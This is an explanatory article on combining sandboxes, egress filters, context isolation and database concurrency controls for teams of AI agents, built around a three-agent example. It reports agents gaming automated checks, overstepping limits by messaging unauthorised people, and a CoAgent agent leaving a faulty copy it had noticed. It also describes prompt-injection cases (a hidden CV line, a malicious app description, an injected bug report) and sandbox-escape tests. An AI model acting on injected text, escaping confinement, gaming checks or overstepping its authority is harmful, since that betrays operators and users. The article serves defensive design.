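# Combining sandboxes with shared databases, messages and rate limits for AI agents: how the layers work and where they fail

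## Untrusted agents, sandboxes and shared services

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or calling online services, over many steps. Some organisations run several agents on one job. Because they cannot fully trust these programs, they often put each one in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes, devices and network addresses a program can reach. The agents still need to share a list of open tasks, a way to pass messages, a source of software packages, and access to outside services that limit how many requests they accept. Any system that more than one sandboxed agent can reach is a shared service. Shared services have their own controls, and combining these with sandboxes gives a layered design. Each layer is a set of controls with its own point of enforcement.

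*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that works in a loop, in which it observes its surroundings, keeps track of its task, decides, acts, and adjusts to the result. A script that always runs the same steps is not an agent in this sense, and neither is a single call to a model. The paper divides the system into the model and a harness, the surrounding software that presents observations, carries out actions, stores files and checks results. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, gives nearly the same definition, with at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools. The division matters for security because a model only produces text, and the ordinary program that turns that text into a command or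 a request can be written to reject it.

An agent's requests to shared services must pass through a gateway, a trusted program that can refuse them. The service behind it usually requires a credential, a secret such as a token or password that it accepts as proof of who is asking and what they may do. Many credentials work for anyone who presents them, so it matters which agent holds which one. The usual rule, called least privilege, is to give each agent only the permissions its task needs.

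*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a demanding test for such arrangements. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the agent should be unable to exceed the authority its operator delegated to it or to use a stolen credential outside the process that credential belongs to, and its actions should leave a record of whose authority lay behind them. Both authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, but the test does not depend on the product. The test clearly rules out letting the model decide which actions are allowed, since whoever hijacked the model would then make that decision too. It does not cover whether the agent acts well within its delegated authority.

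### Three reasons for distrust

An untrusted agent is one whose actions an operator has to limit because it may make mistakes, be hijacked by text it reads, or pursue a goal the operator did not intend.

Agents can cause damage by mistake, without any attacker. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Carlini reports that an agent once issued a command that killed its own process and ended its run. Agents in the experiment could not tell the time and, left alone, would spend hours running tests. Late in the project, new features frequently broke parts of the program that had worked before. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that testing and other standard safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and that mistakes are significantly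 less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. That judgement is about severe harm, but an operator with a shared database also has to care about small damage that happens often.

Attackers hijack agents through prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The author of the text needs no access to the agent. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attackers who plant malicious instructions in data that an agent may later take in. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve the application.

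The title of that post refers to an older attack, in which someone puts a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can stop it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. A language model can't separate them this way, because it takes in instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection, and that they should focus on limiting what a model can do when an injection succeeds. The post cites a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party.

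An agent may also pursue an unintended goal without being attacked. NIST mentions misaligned objectives in general and specification gaming in particular, where a model satisfies the literal wording of its objective in a way its designers did not want. Carlini had to guard against something like a mild form of this. His agents would work on whatever the automated checks rewarded, so the checks had to be nearly perfect to keep the agents from solving the wrong problem. In more serious cases, agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out. NIST's notice lists models with deliberately planted backdoors as a separate category, but for sandbox design they are most similar to models with unintended goals, because in both cases the problem is in the model before it reads the task.

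These reasons for distrust test different layers, so a safeguard against one may not help with another. A nightly backup, for example, can restore data deleted by mistake but can't undo the leak of a password. An agent that makes mistakes runs into problems by accident rather than searching for gaps, so it mostly tests the routine safeguards: the checks a database makes before it accepts a change, the caps on volume, and the means of restoring an earlier version. A hijacked agent acts on an outsider's text with its own permissions, which tests how the operator has divided the credentials and how much authority one agent's messages have over another. An agent with a goal of its own can probe from the inside for as long as it runs, which tests the sandbox's isolation and any route the designers forgot.

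If rows vanish from a table, a log may show which agent deleted them, but not necessarily why. Cautious designers therefore plan for an agent that works against them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security of a product that runs agents on code repositories, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, communicate over unintended channels and abuse the legitimate ones. Its threat model excludes covert channels and side channels, which carry information through by-products such as timing.

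### Why isolation is not enough

Agents would be safest if they shared nothing. Each would in effect have a private computer and could not affect the others, but they also could not work together. Two agents might pick the same bug, neither would know what the other had tried, and an agent that finished a change could not pass it to the agent that publishes it.

Carlini's experiment shows that agents can complete a large project while sharing very little. Sixteen agents each worked in a container, a common kind of sandbox, with a private copy of the code and no internet access. They shared only a code repository, where an agent claimed a task by writing a small file. They had no message service and no lead agent. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. But the shared repository also meant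 that every agent worked from the others' output. They merged one another's changes, and they kept progress files so that a new session, which began with no memory of the work, could learn what had been done.

Agents must share something to coordinate, and anything they share is a path through which one can affect another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works, defines a multi-agent system as at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another, even if the same model runs behind all of them. Messages carry influence between participants, and shared state preserves it after the exchange ends. Delegation passes on authority, and a vote or other joint decision merges several outputs into one. Operators cannot treat these paths as bugs to remove, because they are the reason for running agents together.

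Designers of time-shared computers faced this problem half a century ago and concluded that users should share as few mechanisms as possible, since each shared mechanism may carry information between them. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, names both interconnectedness and autonomy as sources of new risk in its notice of joint guidance with five partner agencies. That guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), has a separate heading for structural risks, alongside privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and accountability. These risks do not mean that sharing does more harm than good overall. Yang and colleagues caution that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and what the operator wants to protect. Dividing a job between agents with different permissions is a security measure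 too, and it works only if the agents can hand work to each other.

### Reader, Fixer and Releaser

Suppose a company maintains a software library and has three agents look after it. Reader reads bug reports, which anyone on the internet can post, and turns them into tasks. Fixer takes a task, edits the code and runs the tests. Releaser builds the library and publishes new versions, and it alone holds the credential that lets it do so. Each agent has its own sandbox. They share

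- a task table, which is a database with one row per task;
- a message service;
- a package mirror, an internal server with copies of the public software packages that a build needs;
- one account with an outside API (a service that programs call over the network), which here looks up known vulnerabilities in packages.

The API provider limits the account to 600 calls a minute across all agents. If the operator splits these evenly, each of the three agents gets 200 calls a minute.

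In an ordinary run, a member of the public reports that the library crashes on dates before 1970. Reader adds a row to the task table with a summary and the steps that reproduce the crash, then sends Fixer the row's number. Fixer claims the row, installs the packages the tests need from the mirror, checks them against the API, corrects the code and attaches the change to the row. It then messages Releaser, which builds and publishes the new version.

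The division of labour follows from least privilege and from the rule that David C passes on. Reader works on text from strangers, so it should have about as much power as a stranger. It can add a task, but it cannot edit code or publish. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) studies a similar pipeline, with a Supervisor, a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor, and describes the same split between agents that retrieve information with few privileges and agents that take consequential actions with many. How much the split protects depends on later controls, such as authorisation and independent checks. Applied strictly, David C's rule would also cover Fixer and Releaser, because Fixer works from Reader's summary of a stranger's text and Releaser works from Fixer's output.

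The operator puts a gateway in front of the table, the message service and the API, and gives each layer a purpose.

| Layer | What it controls | Purpose in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The files, processes and network addresses open to each agent | Keep Reader away from Fixer's working files and Releaser's credential; keep all three from sending data to unapproved addresses |
| Shared store (the task table) | Which agent may add, claim, change or close a task | Stop two agents from claiming one task; stop Reader from marking a change as ready for release |
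| Message service | Who may write to whom, and the sender's name on each message | Stop one agent from posing as another; stop Reader from sending Releaser orders |
| Rate limiter | How many API calls each agent makes in a given time | Stop one agent from using up the 600 calls; keep the total within the provider's limit |

A rate limit caps calls per unit of time, while a quota caps the total, and the company might want both if it pays per call. The package mirror belongs with the sandbox's rules on egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. The mirror lets an agent install packages through one known internal address, without a route to the open internet.

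GitHub's product has much the same parts. Its agent runs in a container with no secrets. A firewall restricts the agent's internet access, a proxy holds the key for calls to the language model, and a gateway holds the keys for other tools. The agent can read the repository, but its writes go only into a buffer. After the agent exits, conventional programs drop any type of operation that the workflow's author did not allow, enforce caps such as three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run, and strip out secrets and unwanted content. A separate job with narrow permissions then applies what is left. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) places its gateway between a read-only environment for the agent and a permission-controlled one for the changes.

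The company in the example is less strict, since Releaser holds a live credential. Dantuluri and Sundi describe the usual practice as even looser, with frameworks giving tools long-lived credentials and passing authority to other agents without narrowing it.

### The properties an operator wants

Security engineers usually ask for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and NIST lists the same three as properties that even an uncompromised model's behaviour may threaten. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those who should have it. In the example, this covers the publishing credential and the code of a security fix before the company releases it. Integrity means that data and software change only in permitted ways, so the task table records what really happened and the published library contains only changes that passed the tests. Availability means that the services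 work when someone needs them, so Fixer can still reach the API while Reader works through a large number of reports.

The ability to undo actions is also useful with agents. In its notice, NIST asks developers how far they have got with "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted actions. In the example, what the operator can undo depends on the service. The operator can restore a row in the task table from its history, and can restart Fixer from an earlier state but cannot undo its having read a message. The allowance of API calls resets each minute. The operator can cancel a leaked credential but cannot undo what someone has already done with it, and a published version may be on thousands of machines before anyone looks at it.

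Yang and colleagues argue that any preventive defence must intervene before an action's effect becomes irreversible. GitHub's buffer is a practical way to do this, because an operator can discard a staged change without consequences. Undoing an action requires a record of what happened, and GitHub logs activity at the firewall, the proxy and the gateway so that engineers can reconstruct a run.

The four properties conflict to some extent. A complete log helps with undoing changes, but it also gathers every agent's data in one place. Yang and colleagues make the same point about central monitoring, which covers more activity but has to hold more sensitive data. A low cap on Reader's calls keeps the API available to Fixer but slows Reader down when many reports arrive. The company has to choose which property to favor for each service. Availability probably comes first for the API account,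 but with the publishing credential the company can accept a slow release if that keeps a bad one from going out.

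## What a sandbox confines and what it leaves open

To open a file or a network connection, a program makes a system call, which is a request for the kernel (the core of the operating system) to do the work. Sandboxes differ mainly in which software handles that call. In the example, Fixer has to open a source file and then connect to the package mirror, and each kind of isolation handles both steps differently.

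### Opening a file and a connection

With operating-system restrictions alone, Fixer's call goes to the machine's own kernel, which also enforces the operator's rules. A filter can forbid some kinds of call. Other rules limit which files the process may open, and a namespace gives it a private view of the machine's files, processes or network devices. If the rules allow the call, the kernel opens the file or starts the connection. Fixer can therefore reach any flaw in the kernel code that handles a permitted call. The developers of gVisor, a competing kind of sandbox, point out that operators have to tailor call filters to each program, and that a filter loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed.

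A container combines these restrictions with its own file system and limits on memory and processor time. When Fixer opens a file, the kernel looks for it in the container's file tree, where the host's other files don't appear. A network connection usually leaves through a virtual network device, where the host can filter it. But the container still uses the host's kernel, and code in the container has direct access to some of the kernel's functions, as Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains.

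The operator also has to trust the container runtime, the program that sets up the container. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a flaw, since patched, in a runtime called runc. It left open a reference to a directory on the host, through which a specially made container could reach the host's files. The survey also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable models could find and exploit known weaknesses deliberately placed in containers. That result is about faulty containers, but the faults included ordinary misconfiguration.

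gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and reimplements the Linux system calls. To open one of the host's files, it can go through a helper process, the Gofer, which returns a handle to the file if the operator has exposed it. With a setting called directfs, the Sentry can open such files itself. For a connection, the Sentry builds the network packets itself and writes them to a virtual network device. As gVisor's *Security Model* describes, the Sentry never passes a program's call straight through to the host. It makes a small set of host calls of its own, and these don't include creating network sockets unless the operator turns on a mode called host networking. An attacker therefore has to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel to get out. The price is compatibility, because a program can't use any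 kernel feature that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt.

Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud division AWS released in 2018, runs each workload in a small virtual machine with its own complete Linux kernel. This inner kernel finds Fixer's file on a virtual disk. If the data isn't already in memory, the kernel requests blocks from the disk, and the Firecracker process on the host reads them from a backing file. For a network connection, the inner kernel sends packets to a virtual network card, and Firecracker passes them to the host's network. AWS provided very few virtual devices, such as a disk, a network card and a one-button keyboard for resets, so that an attacker has less to exploit. A separate program, the jailer, puts Firecracker itself into a restrictive sandbox before the virtual machine boots.

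| Isolation | What the operator has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The whole host kernel, and the rules for this program | Work to write and maintain the rules |
| Container | The host kernel, the runtime and its configuration | Little beyond an ordinary process |
| gVisor | The Sentry, the Gofer and a small part of the host kernel | Slower system calls, file access and networking |
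| Firecracker | The processor's virtualisation features, the host's support for them, and Firecracker | Memory for a second kernel, and time to boot it |

None of the four reliably stops side-channel attacks on the processor. Virtual machines have the best reputation for stopping other kinds of attack, and gVisor's own documentation calls them the "gold standard" of isolation. gVisor competes with virtual machines, so its documentation isn't a neutral source, but it also argues that virtualisation hardware doesn't make a system secure by itself, because the software that imitates devices can have exploitable flaws too.

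### What isolation costs

The best production figures for gVisor come from the Chinese payments company Ant. Its engineers reported in gVisor (2021) that intercepting a system call takes about 800 nanoseconds, while an entire native call takes about 70. After tuning, though, 70 per cent of their applications lost less than 1 per cent of performance, and another 25 per cent lost less than 3 per cent. Most programs spend their time on computation, which gVisor doesn't intercept. Databases and other programs that constantly read, write or use the network do slow down, according to gVisor's *Production guide*. Fixer is probably somewhere in between. Installing packages and searching through source files take many small file operations, but it also spends long periods waiting for a model's reply.

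AWS says Firecracker starts a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds on one of its server types. *Firecracker* (2021), a blog post by a programmer who used the software, quotes the project's specification, which measures this time from the start command to the start of the first program inside the virtual machine. Loading Fixer's tools therefore takes extra time. The programmer had waited about a minute for an ordinary cloud machine to start.

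*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) is the engineers' own account of the system. A summary of the paper, also titled *Firecracker* (2020), lists a boot time of about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the handling of the start command. Each virtual machine added about 3 megabytes of memory, compared with 131 for the general-purpose program QEMU. Disk access was the weak point. These figures are five to eight years old and come from particular machines, so they are more useful as a guide to scale than as a forecast. An agent's task often lasts minutes, so a tenth of a second rarely matters. It was practical for the company to start a fresh virtual machine for every bug.

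A stronger sandbox boundary doesn't reduce what the operator deliberately allows through it. An attacker who takes over a program inside gVisor still has whatever access the operator configured for that program. Similarly, gVisor's *Performance Guide* notes that a sandbox may do little to protect a trusted database. The valuable data is already inside, so an attacker doesn't need to break out. The same applies to the task table and to any credential that an agent holds in its own sandbox.

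### Egress control

Each kind of sandbox can cut off the network entirely, but an agent that uses shared services needs some network access. Egress control determines which destinations the agent can reach, and it is separate from the mechanism that isolates the code. gVisor's developers leave egress control to the operator, who applies network controls from outside the container. Researchers have given egress control little attention, and it is the main subject of only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey.

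The usual starting point is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. Fixer's list would contain the package mirror and the gateway. The alternative is a denylist, which names what is forbidden, so its author has to foresee every route an agent might take. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 shell-command denylists published on GitHub, in which between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent were easy to get around, depending on the type of bypass. A denylist of network addresses has the same weakness.

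A firewall can enforce an allowlist by address, but it usually can't inspect what the agent does at an allowed address. A proxy can inspect more because it makes the connection on the agent's behalf. If the operator lets it read the decrypted request, it can allow Fixer to download a package from a server but refuse an upload to the same server. It can also attach a credential that the agent never sees, as GitHub's proxy does. ceLLMate, another system in Rashidi's survey, confines browser agents at this level, on the reasoning that any change an agent makes to a website must reach the site as a web request.

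These controls should run outside the sandbox. Many programs will use a proxy when a setting specifies one, but an agent that can run commands can change the setting or choose a program that ignores it. If the host instead discards every packet that isn't going to the proxy, the agent can't change that rule without escaping the sandbox.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tests this on four open-source personal agents. OpenClaw is a popular general-purpose assistant, Nanobot is a smaller one, IronClaw is built for security, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's wrapper that runs all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox. IronClaw checks some of its tools against a list of approved web addresses, while NemoClaw filters network traffic for everything inside the sandbox. When the researchers tried to make each agent fetch an arbitrary web page, only NemoClaw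 blocked the attempt. Pirch and colleagues conclude that operators have to apply egress rules to every route, including email, messaging and shell commands, because an attacker will use any route left out.

In a second test, all four agents sent messages to people they had no authority to contact, and NemoClaw's filter didn't stop them. An address filter does little here because the agent needs the messaging service for its normal work and the recipient's name is inside the permitted traffic. For bug reports, gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* similarly counts a leak as a flaw in gVisor only if the data left in a way the configuration was meant to prevent. Permitted traffic can also carry hidden information in its timing or pattern, which is part of the confinement problem in computer science.

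### Isolating code and isolating context

A model's context is the text it works from at each step, including its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of earlier commands. Isolating code limits what a running program can touch, but an operator has to isolate context separately to limit which pieces of text one model reads together. For example, an agent might run every command in a new virtual machine and still collect all the results in one context, where a sentence from a web page can influence what the agent does next with a private file.

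*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that separates both. It is designed for assistants, such as ChatGPT, that can use several third-party apps. Each app is largely a plain-language description plus an API address, and the assistant loads the descriptions of different apps into one context. The researchers also built a system without isolation for comparison. There, they wrote a ride-hailing app whose description included an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fares, and the model followed it. In another test, with no attacker involved, the model gave a travel app the user's history of heart surgery, which the user had mentioned only to book a doctor's appointment.

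IsolateGPT gives each app its own compartment, called a spoke, with a separate process, its own instance of a language model and its own memory. A central hub joins the spokes, and a request that needs two apps goes through these steps:

1. The hub receives the user's request, plans which apps it will need, and passes the main app's spoke the relevant data with the user's permission.
2. If that spoke needs help from another app, it names a function, such as finding a file. It can't contact the other spoke directly.
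3. The hub sends back the format for the request and for the reply.
4. The spoke fills in the request, and the hub forwards it once the user agrees.
5. The second spoke does the work, and its reply returns through the hub, again with the user's agreement.

Conventional code handles the messages at both ends, so no model reads an injected instruction while it is in transit. The code discards any message in the wrong format. It can check dates, whole numbers and web addresses, but not free text, which the user has to read. The hub compares each request with its original plan and shows a warning if the request is unexpected.

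The researchers ran 1,598 attacks, most of them from an existing benchmark. Against the unisolated system, 20.2 per cent succeeded, and the others mostly failed because the model, GPT-4, detected them. With IsolateGPT, 7.6 per cent of the attacks led to a permission request, and every request carried a warning. The two percentages aren't comparable, because an attack that reaches this stage works only if the user ignores the warning, and the experiment didn't measure how often users would. A team of agents that runs overnight has nobody to read the warning, so an operator who copied this design would have to replace the user with fixed rules.

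Isolation slowed the system down but didn't make its answers worse. Both systems gave the right final answer to every query that used a single app or several independent apps, and to 95 per cent of those in which apps had to work together. Isolation added less than 30 per cent to the time for 75.73 per cent of the queries, but 42 of the 103 queries used no app and so involved little to isolate. The average time rose from 30 seconds to 65 for queries with several independent apps, and from 25 seconds to 49 where apps had to collaborate. These times don't include how long a person needs to read and decide on permission requests, because the tests granted every permission automatically. The extra time came almost entirely from planning and looking up stored data, not from the barrier between processes. The researchers expected to reduce it with further engineering, since their prototype started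 every spoke from scratch. In a sample of a tenth of the queries, the isolated system cost 1.85 times as much to run.

Wu and colleagues designed IsolateGPT to keep an attack on one app from spreading to another, such as from the email app to the cloud drive. It doesn't try to protect an app from the material that app reads, so a malicious email could still take over the email app.

Two years later, Pirch and colleagues looked for something similar in their four agents and found no deliberate policy of isolation in any of them. They compare an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the surrounding software as the kernel. An operating system gives each program its own memory, so programs can exchange data only through explicit channels. The four agents let successive tools leave their results in the same context, where the output of one can influence the next.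 Material sometimes dropped out when an agent summarised a long context, but the summarising was done to save space rather than to isolate tools.

They then ran 16 kinds of attack on each agent, restoring its virtual machine to a clean state before every run. A monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent did, so the results didn't depend on the agent's account. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed every test. The benefit of a sandbox was clearest in NemoClaw, which blocked four of the five attacks on protected resources such as program files and stored credentials, but none of the five that crossed between users, add-on skills or the agent's memory. All four agents let one user extract data from another user's session.

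These results probably overstate how often such attacks work, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in up to three attempts. They also used the recommended default settings, and stricter ones might have prevented some attacks. Some of the leaks between users were failures of ordinary access control, which an operator could fix without changing what the model reads. To address the shared context itself, Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs, and separate channels for its input and output.

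### A permitted row

The company's three agents already have separate contexts, much like IsolateGPT's spokes, and the gateway sits between them like the hub. But the task table is designed to pass text between contexts.

Suppose a bug report contains an injected instruction to replace the library's date package with a different one, and Reader includes this in its summary as the recommended fix. Reader's connection succeeds because the gateway is on its allowlist. The gateway accepts the request because Reader's job is to add tasks, and the database stores a valid row. Fixer later reads the row over its own permitted connection. Every control has worked correctly, but Fixer's model treats the recommendation as part of the task.

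A sandbox restricts where bytes may go, regardless of what they mean to the recipient. If the company moved Reader from a container to Firecracker, a different kernel would handle the connection, but the same row would arrive. Fixer's sandbox still limits the damage, because Fixer can install only what the mirror holds and can't reach Releaser's credential. But if the mirror has the package, the sandbox lets Fixer install it and attach the changed code to the row for Releaser.

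The company could narrow the opening by giving the row more structure. A version number and a date that causes the crash can go into separate fields, which the gateway can check as IsolateGPT does with dates and numbers. But Fixer also needs a description of the problem, and a format check can't detect whether a sentence there will act as an instruction.

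## Shared databases and repositories as a means of coordination

When an agent writes to Reader's row, the database can check which agent it is, whether it may change the row, and whether the row has changed since the agent last read it, but it can't evaluate the sentence stored there. These checks matter because stored state is often all that separate agents share.

### Task tables, repositories and blackboards

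Agents can coordinate through a shared task table in which each row is a task with a status. An agent looks for a row marked "new", changes it to "claimed" and adds its own name, so that agents looking later pick a different row. A code repository holds the work and its history, and agents can keep their task list there too.

The agents in Carlini's compiler project of February 2026 did both, in a repository managed by git, a common version-control program. An agent claimed a task by pushing (uploading) a small file to the shared copy. Git rejects a push if someone else has changed the shared copy since the agent last fetched it. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the second therefore had to fetch the first one's claim and choose another task. After finishing a task, an agent fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, pushed the result and deleted its claim. The merges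 often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

Claims only helped while the project had many separate tasks. When the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by dividing the work, without changing the locks. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. A failure then pointed to the files the agents' compiler had handled, so the agents could look for different bugs in different files.

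A blackboard is a shared space where agents post partial results and read what others have posted, without addressing a specific agent. The idea goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system described in 1980. Edwards-Alexander (2026), in *An Accidental Blackboard*, reports that agents started using one without being told to. Ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks were building an airline operations system with many agents in one repository. The agents kept their plans there and had instructions to commit their work constantly. When one agent marked a line of its plan as in progress, another would see this and leave that line alone until it was finished.

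The constant commits overloaded the automatic builds, so the engineers told the agents to push less often, and the progress updates stopped. Edwards-Alexander concludes that a blackboard should be separate from source control. He also doubts that he could reliably get the agents to repeat the behaviour.

### A lost update

Suppose row 41 of the company's task table, which covers the date bug, has a field listing the reasons not to release yet. At first the list contains only "docs", because the documentation is out of date. Fixer then finds a test that fails on 32-bit machines, and Releaser finds a licence problem in a package. Each agent reads the list, adds an entry and writes the whole list back.

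| Step | Fixer | Releaser | List in row 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the list | | docs |
| 2 | | Reads the list | docs |
| 3 | | Writes "docs, licence" | docs, licence |
| 4 | Writes "docs, 32-bit" | | docs, 32-bit |

Releaser's entry has disappeared, and neither agent received an error. Once the documentation and the test are in order, the list will be empty and the library can be released with the licence problem unresolved. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, call this a lost update. One transaction reads an item, another changes it, and the first then overwrites that change based on what it read earlier. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a test in which four agents wrote at the same time to one entry in a store that kept only the last write. All 20 trials had silent overwrites. The test was built to cause collisions, so it doesn't indicate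 how often they happen in ordinary use.

A lock prevents the collision by making agents wait. Fixer locks row 41 before reading it, and Releaser can't start its update until Fixer has written the list and released the lock.

With optimistic concurrency, no agent waits, and the database checks for a conflict just before it writes. The row has a version number, say 7, and Fixer asks the database to store the new list only if the version is still 7. Releaser's write has already raised it to 8, so the database changes nothing and Fixer has to read the row again. Carlini's lock files depend on this kind of check, since an agent can claim a task only if git accepts its push.

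A transaction groups reads and writes so that all of them take effect when it commits, or none do when it rolls back. The operator also chooses an isolation level (unrelated to sandbox isolation), which determines how far simultaneous transactions can affect one another. The default in PostgreSQL is Read Committed, where each command works with the data that other transactions had committed before the command began. This level allows the lost update because Fixer's command overwrites the newest version of the list.

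At the next level, Repeatable Read, a whole transaction works from a snapshot, a consistent view of the data from when the transaction started. According to PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, the database does not let a transaction change a row that another transaction has changed since the snapshot. It rolls back Fixer's transaction with an error. Fixer has to restart the whole transaction, and this time it reads both entries and adds a third.

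Fixer could also send the instruction "add '32-bit' to whatever is in the list" instead of a whole new list. The default level handles this correctly, as it does two simultaneous deposits to one bank account. But an agent that rewrites a paragraph of a summary can't easily express the change as an addition.

### Write skew

Two agents can also break a rule without writing to the same row. Suppose the company never wants to publish a version while a fix in it is open. Row 41 records the state of the fix and row 42 the state of the release. Fixer may reopen a fix only while the release is waiting, and Releaser may start publishing only when the fix is done. Just as Releaser prepares to publish, Fixer discovers that some old dates still crash the library.

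| Step | Fixer | Releaser | Row 41 (fix) | Row 42 (release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads both rows | | done | waiting |
| 2 | | Reads both rows | done | waiting |
| 3 | Sets row 41 to "reopened" and commits | | reopened | waiting |
| 4 | | Sets row 42 to "publishing" and commits | reopened | publishing |

Both agents checked the rule and both acted correctly on what they read, but the company is now publishing a version with an open fix. If they had taken turns, whichever agent went later would have read the other's change and stopped. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) writes the same pattern in database notation as

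`r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y] c1 c2`

where `r1[x]` means that transaction 1 reads item x, `w` stands for a write and `c` for a commit. Here Fixer is transaction 1, Releaser is transaction 2, and x and y are rows 41 and 42.

Repeatable Read in PostgreSQL doesn't prevent this, because it only detects conflicts between transactions that change the same row. A version check on the row being written fails for the same reason. PostgreSQL's strictest level, Serializable, also tracks what each transaction reads. Fixer read row 42 before Releaser changed it, so Fixer has to come first in any equivalent order that runs the transactions one at a time. But Releaser read row 41 before Fixer changed it, so Releaser also has to come first, and no order satisfies both conditions. As the examples in the PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI* show, the transaction that commits first stands and the database rolls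 back the other. Releaser therefore tries again, reads "reopened" and doesn't publish.

| PostgreSQL level | Lost update | Write skew |
|---|---|---|
| Read Committed (default) | Possible | Possible |
| Repeatable Read | Prevented | Possible |
| Serializable | Prevented | Prevented |

Other databases may use the same names for different guarantees. Berenson and colleagues describe a version of Repeatable Read in which a transaction holds a lock on every row it has read until it finishes. That version does prevent write skew.

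*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a closely related failure on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers under common management. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty software image. The other had to create a trial copy of one service, using the same image as the original. The repairing agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read the image before the repair. Both reported success, but the cluster ended up with a trial copy running the faulty image, which would have received live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the correct image. The repairing agent's final check listed the copy, but the agent decided that it was outside its task.

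### Locks and retries when agents are slow

Engineers designed these mechanisms for transactions that last milliseconds. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model takes seconds or minutes to produce its next step, while the resulting action takes milliseconds. Other agents can therefore change the shared data many times between when an agent reads it and when it acts.

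Keeping one transaction open the whole time works badly. PostgreSQL's documentation advises against leaving a transaction idle longer than necessary, and Berenson and colleagues expected long updates to be aborted when they compete with short ones under snapshot isolation. Agents also tend to read widely, and if Fixer scans the entire table for background, a change to any row might count as a conflict at the Serializable level.

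The agent's harness could instead read in one transaction and write in another. But then both anomalies return at every isolation level, because the database has no record that the write depended on the earlier read. To let the gateway check that dependency, Releaser's request would name the rows it relied on and the versions it read. The gateway would then open a brief Serializable transaction, compare the versions and write only if they still matched. This prevents the write skew only if Releaser names row 41 as well as row 42, and a careless or hijacked agent might omit row 41. Where the operator knows the rule in advance, the gateway itself should look up the state of the fix.

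Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, tried both locks and version checks with its agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a design in which agents of equal rank chose their own work through one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some failed to release the lock or tried to take it when they already held it, and others changed the file without taking the lock at all. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports that more prompting didn't help.

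Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that a write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes. The engineers eventually gave the agents different roles. Planners now divide the project into tasks, and each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository without talking to other workers. At its peak, this system made about 1,000 commits an hour while building a web browser.

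The two companies' accounts are consistent, although neither company ran a controlled comparison. Cursor's agents shared one lock for the whole task list, while Carlini's claimed each task separately, so they had less reason to wait for one another. Cursor's lock was also a convention that an agent could ignore. A database can take the lock itself as part of each write, so an agent cannot skip it. It can also put a time limit on a lock, but the limit may expire while the agent is still waiting for its model to reply.

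Lyu and colleagues tested the classical methods on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same state. Without any coordination, only 13 per cent of the trials succeeded. With locks, agents deadlocked, each waiting for a lock that another held, an average of 0.81 times per trial, and the team was only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another. With optimistic concurrency, an average of 0.95 attempts per trial had to start again. The team then worked at 0.93 times the speed of agents taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers chose these workloads to produce conflicts, so agents that rarely touch the same data would lose much less.

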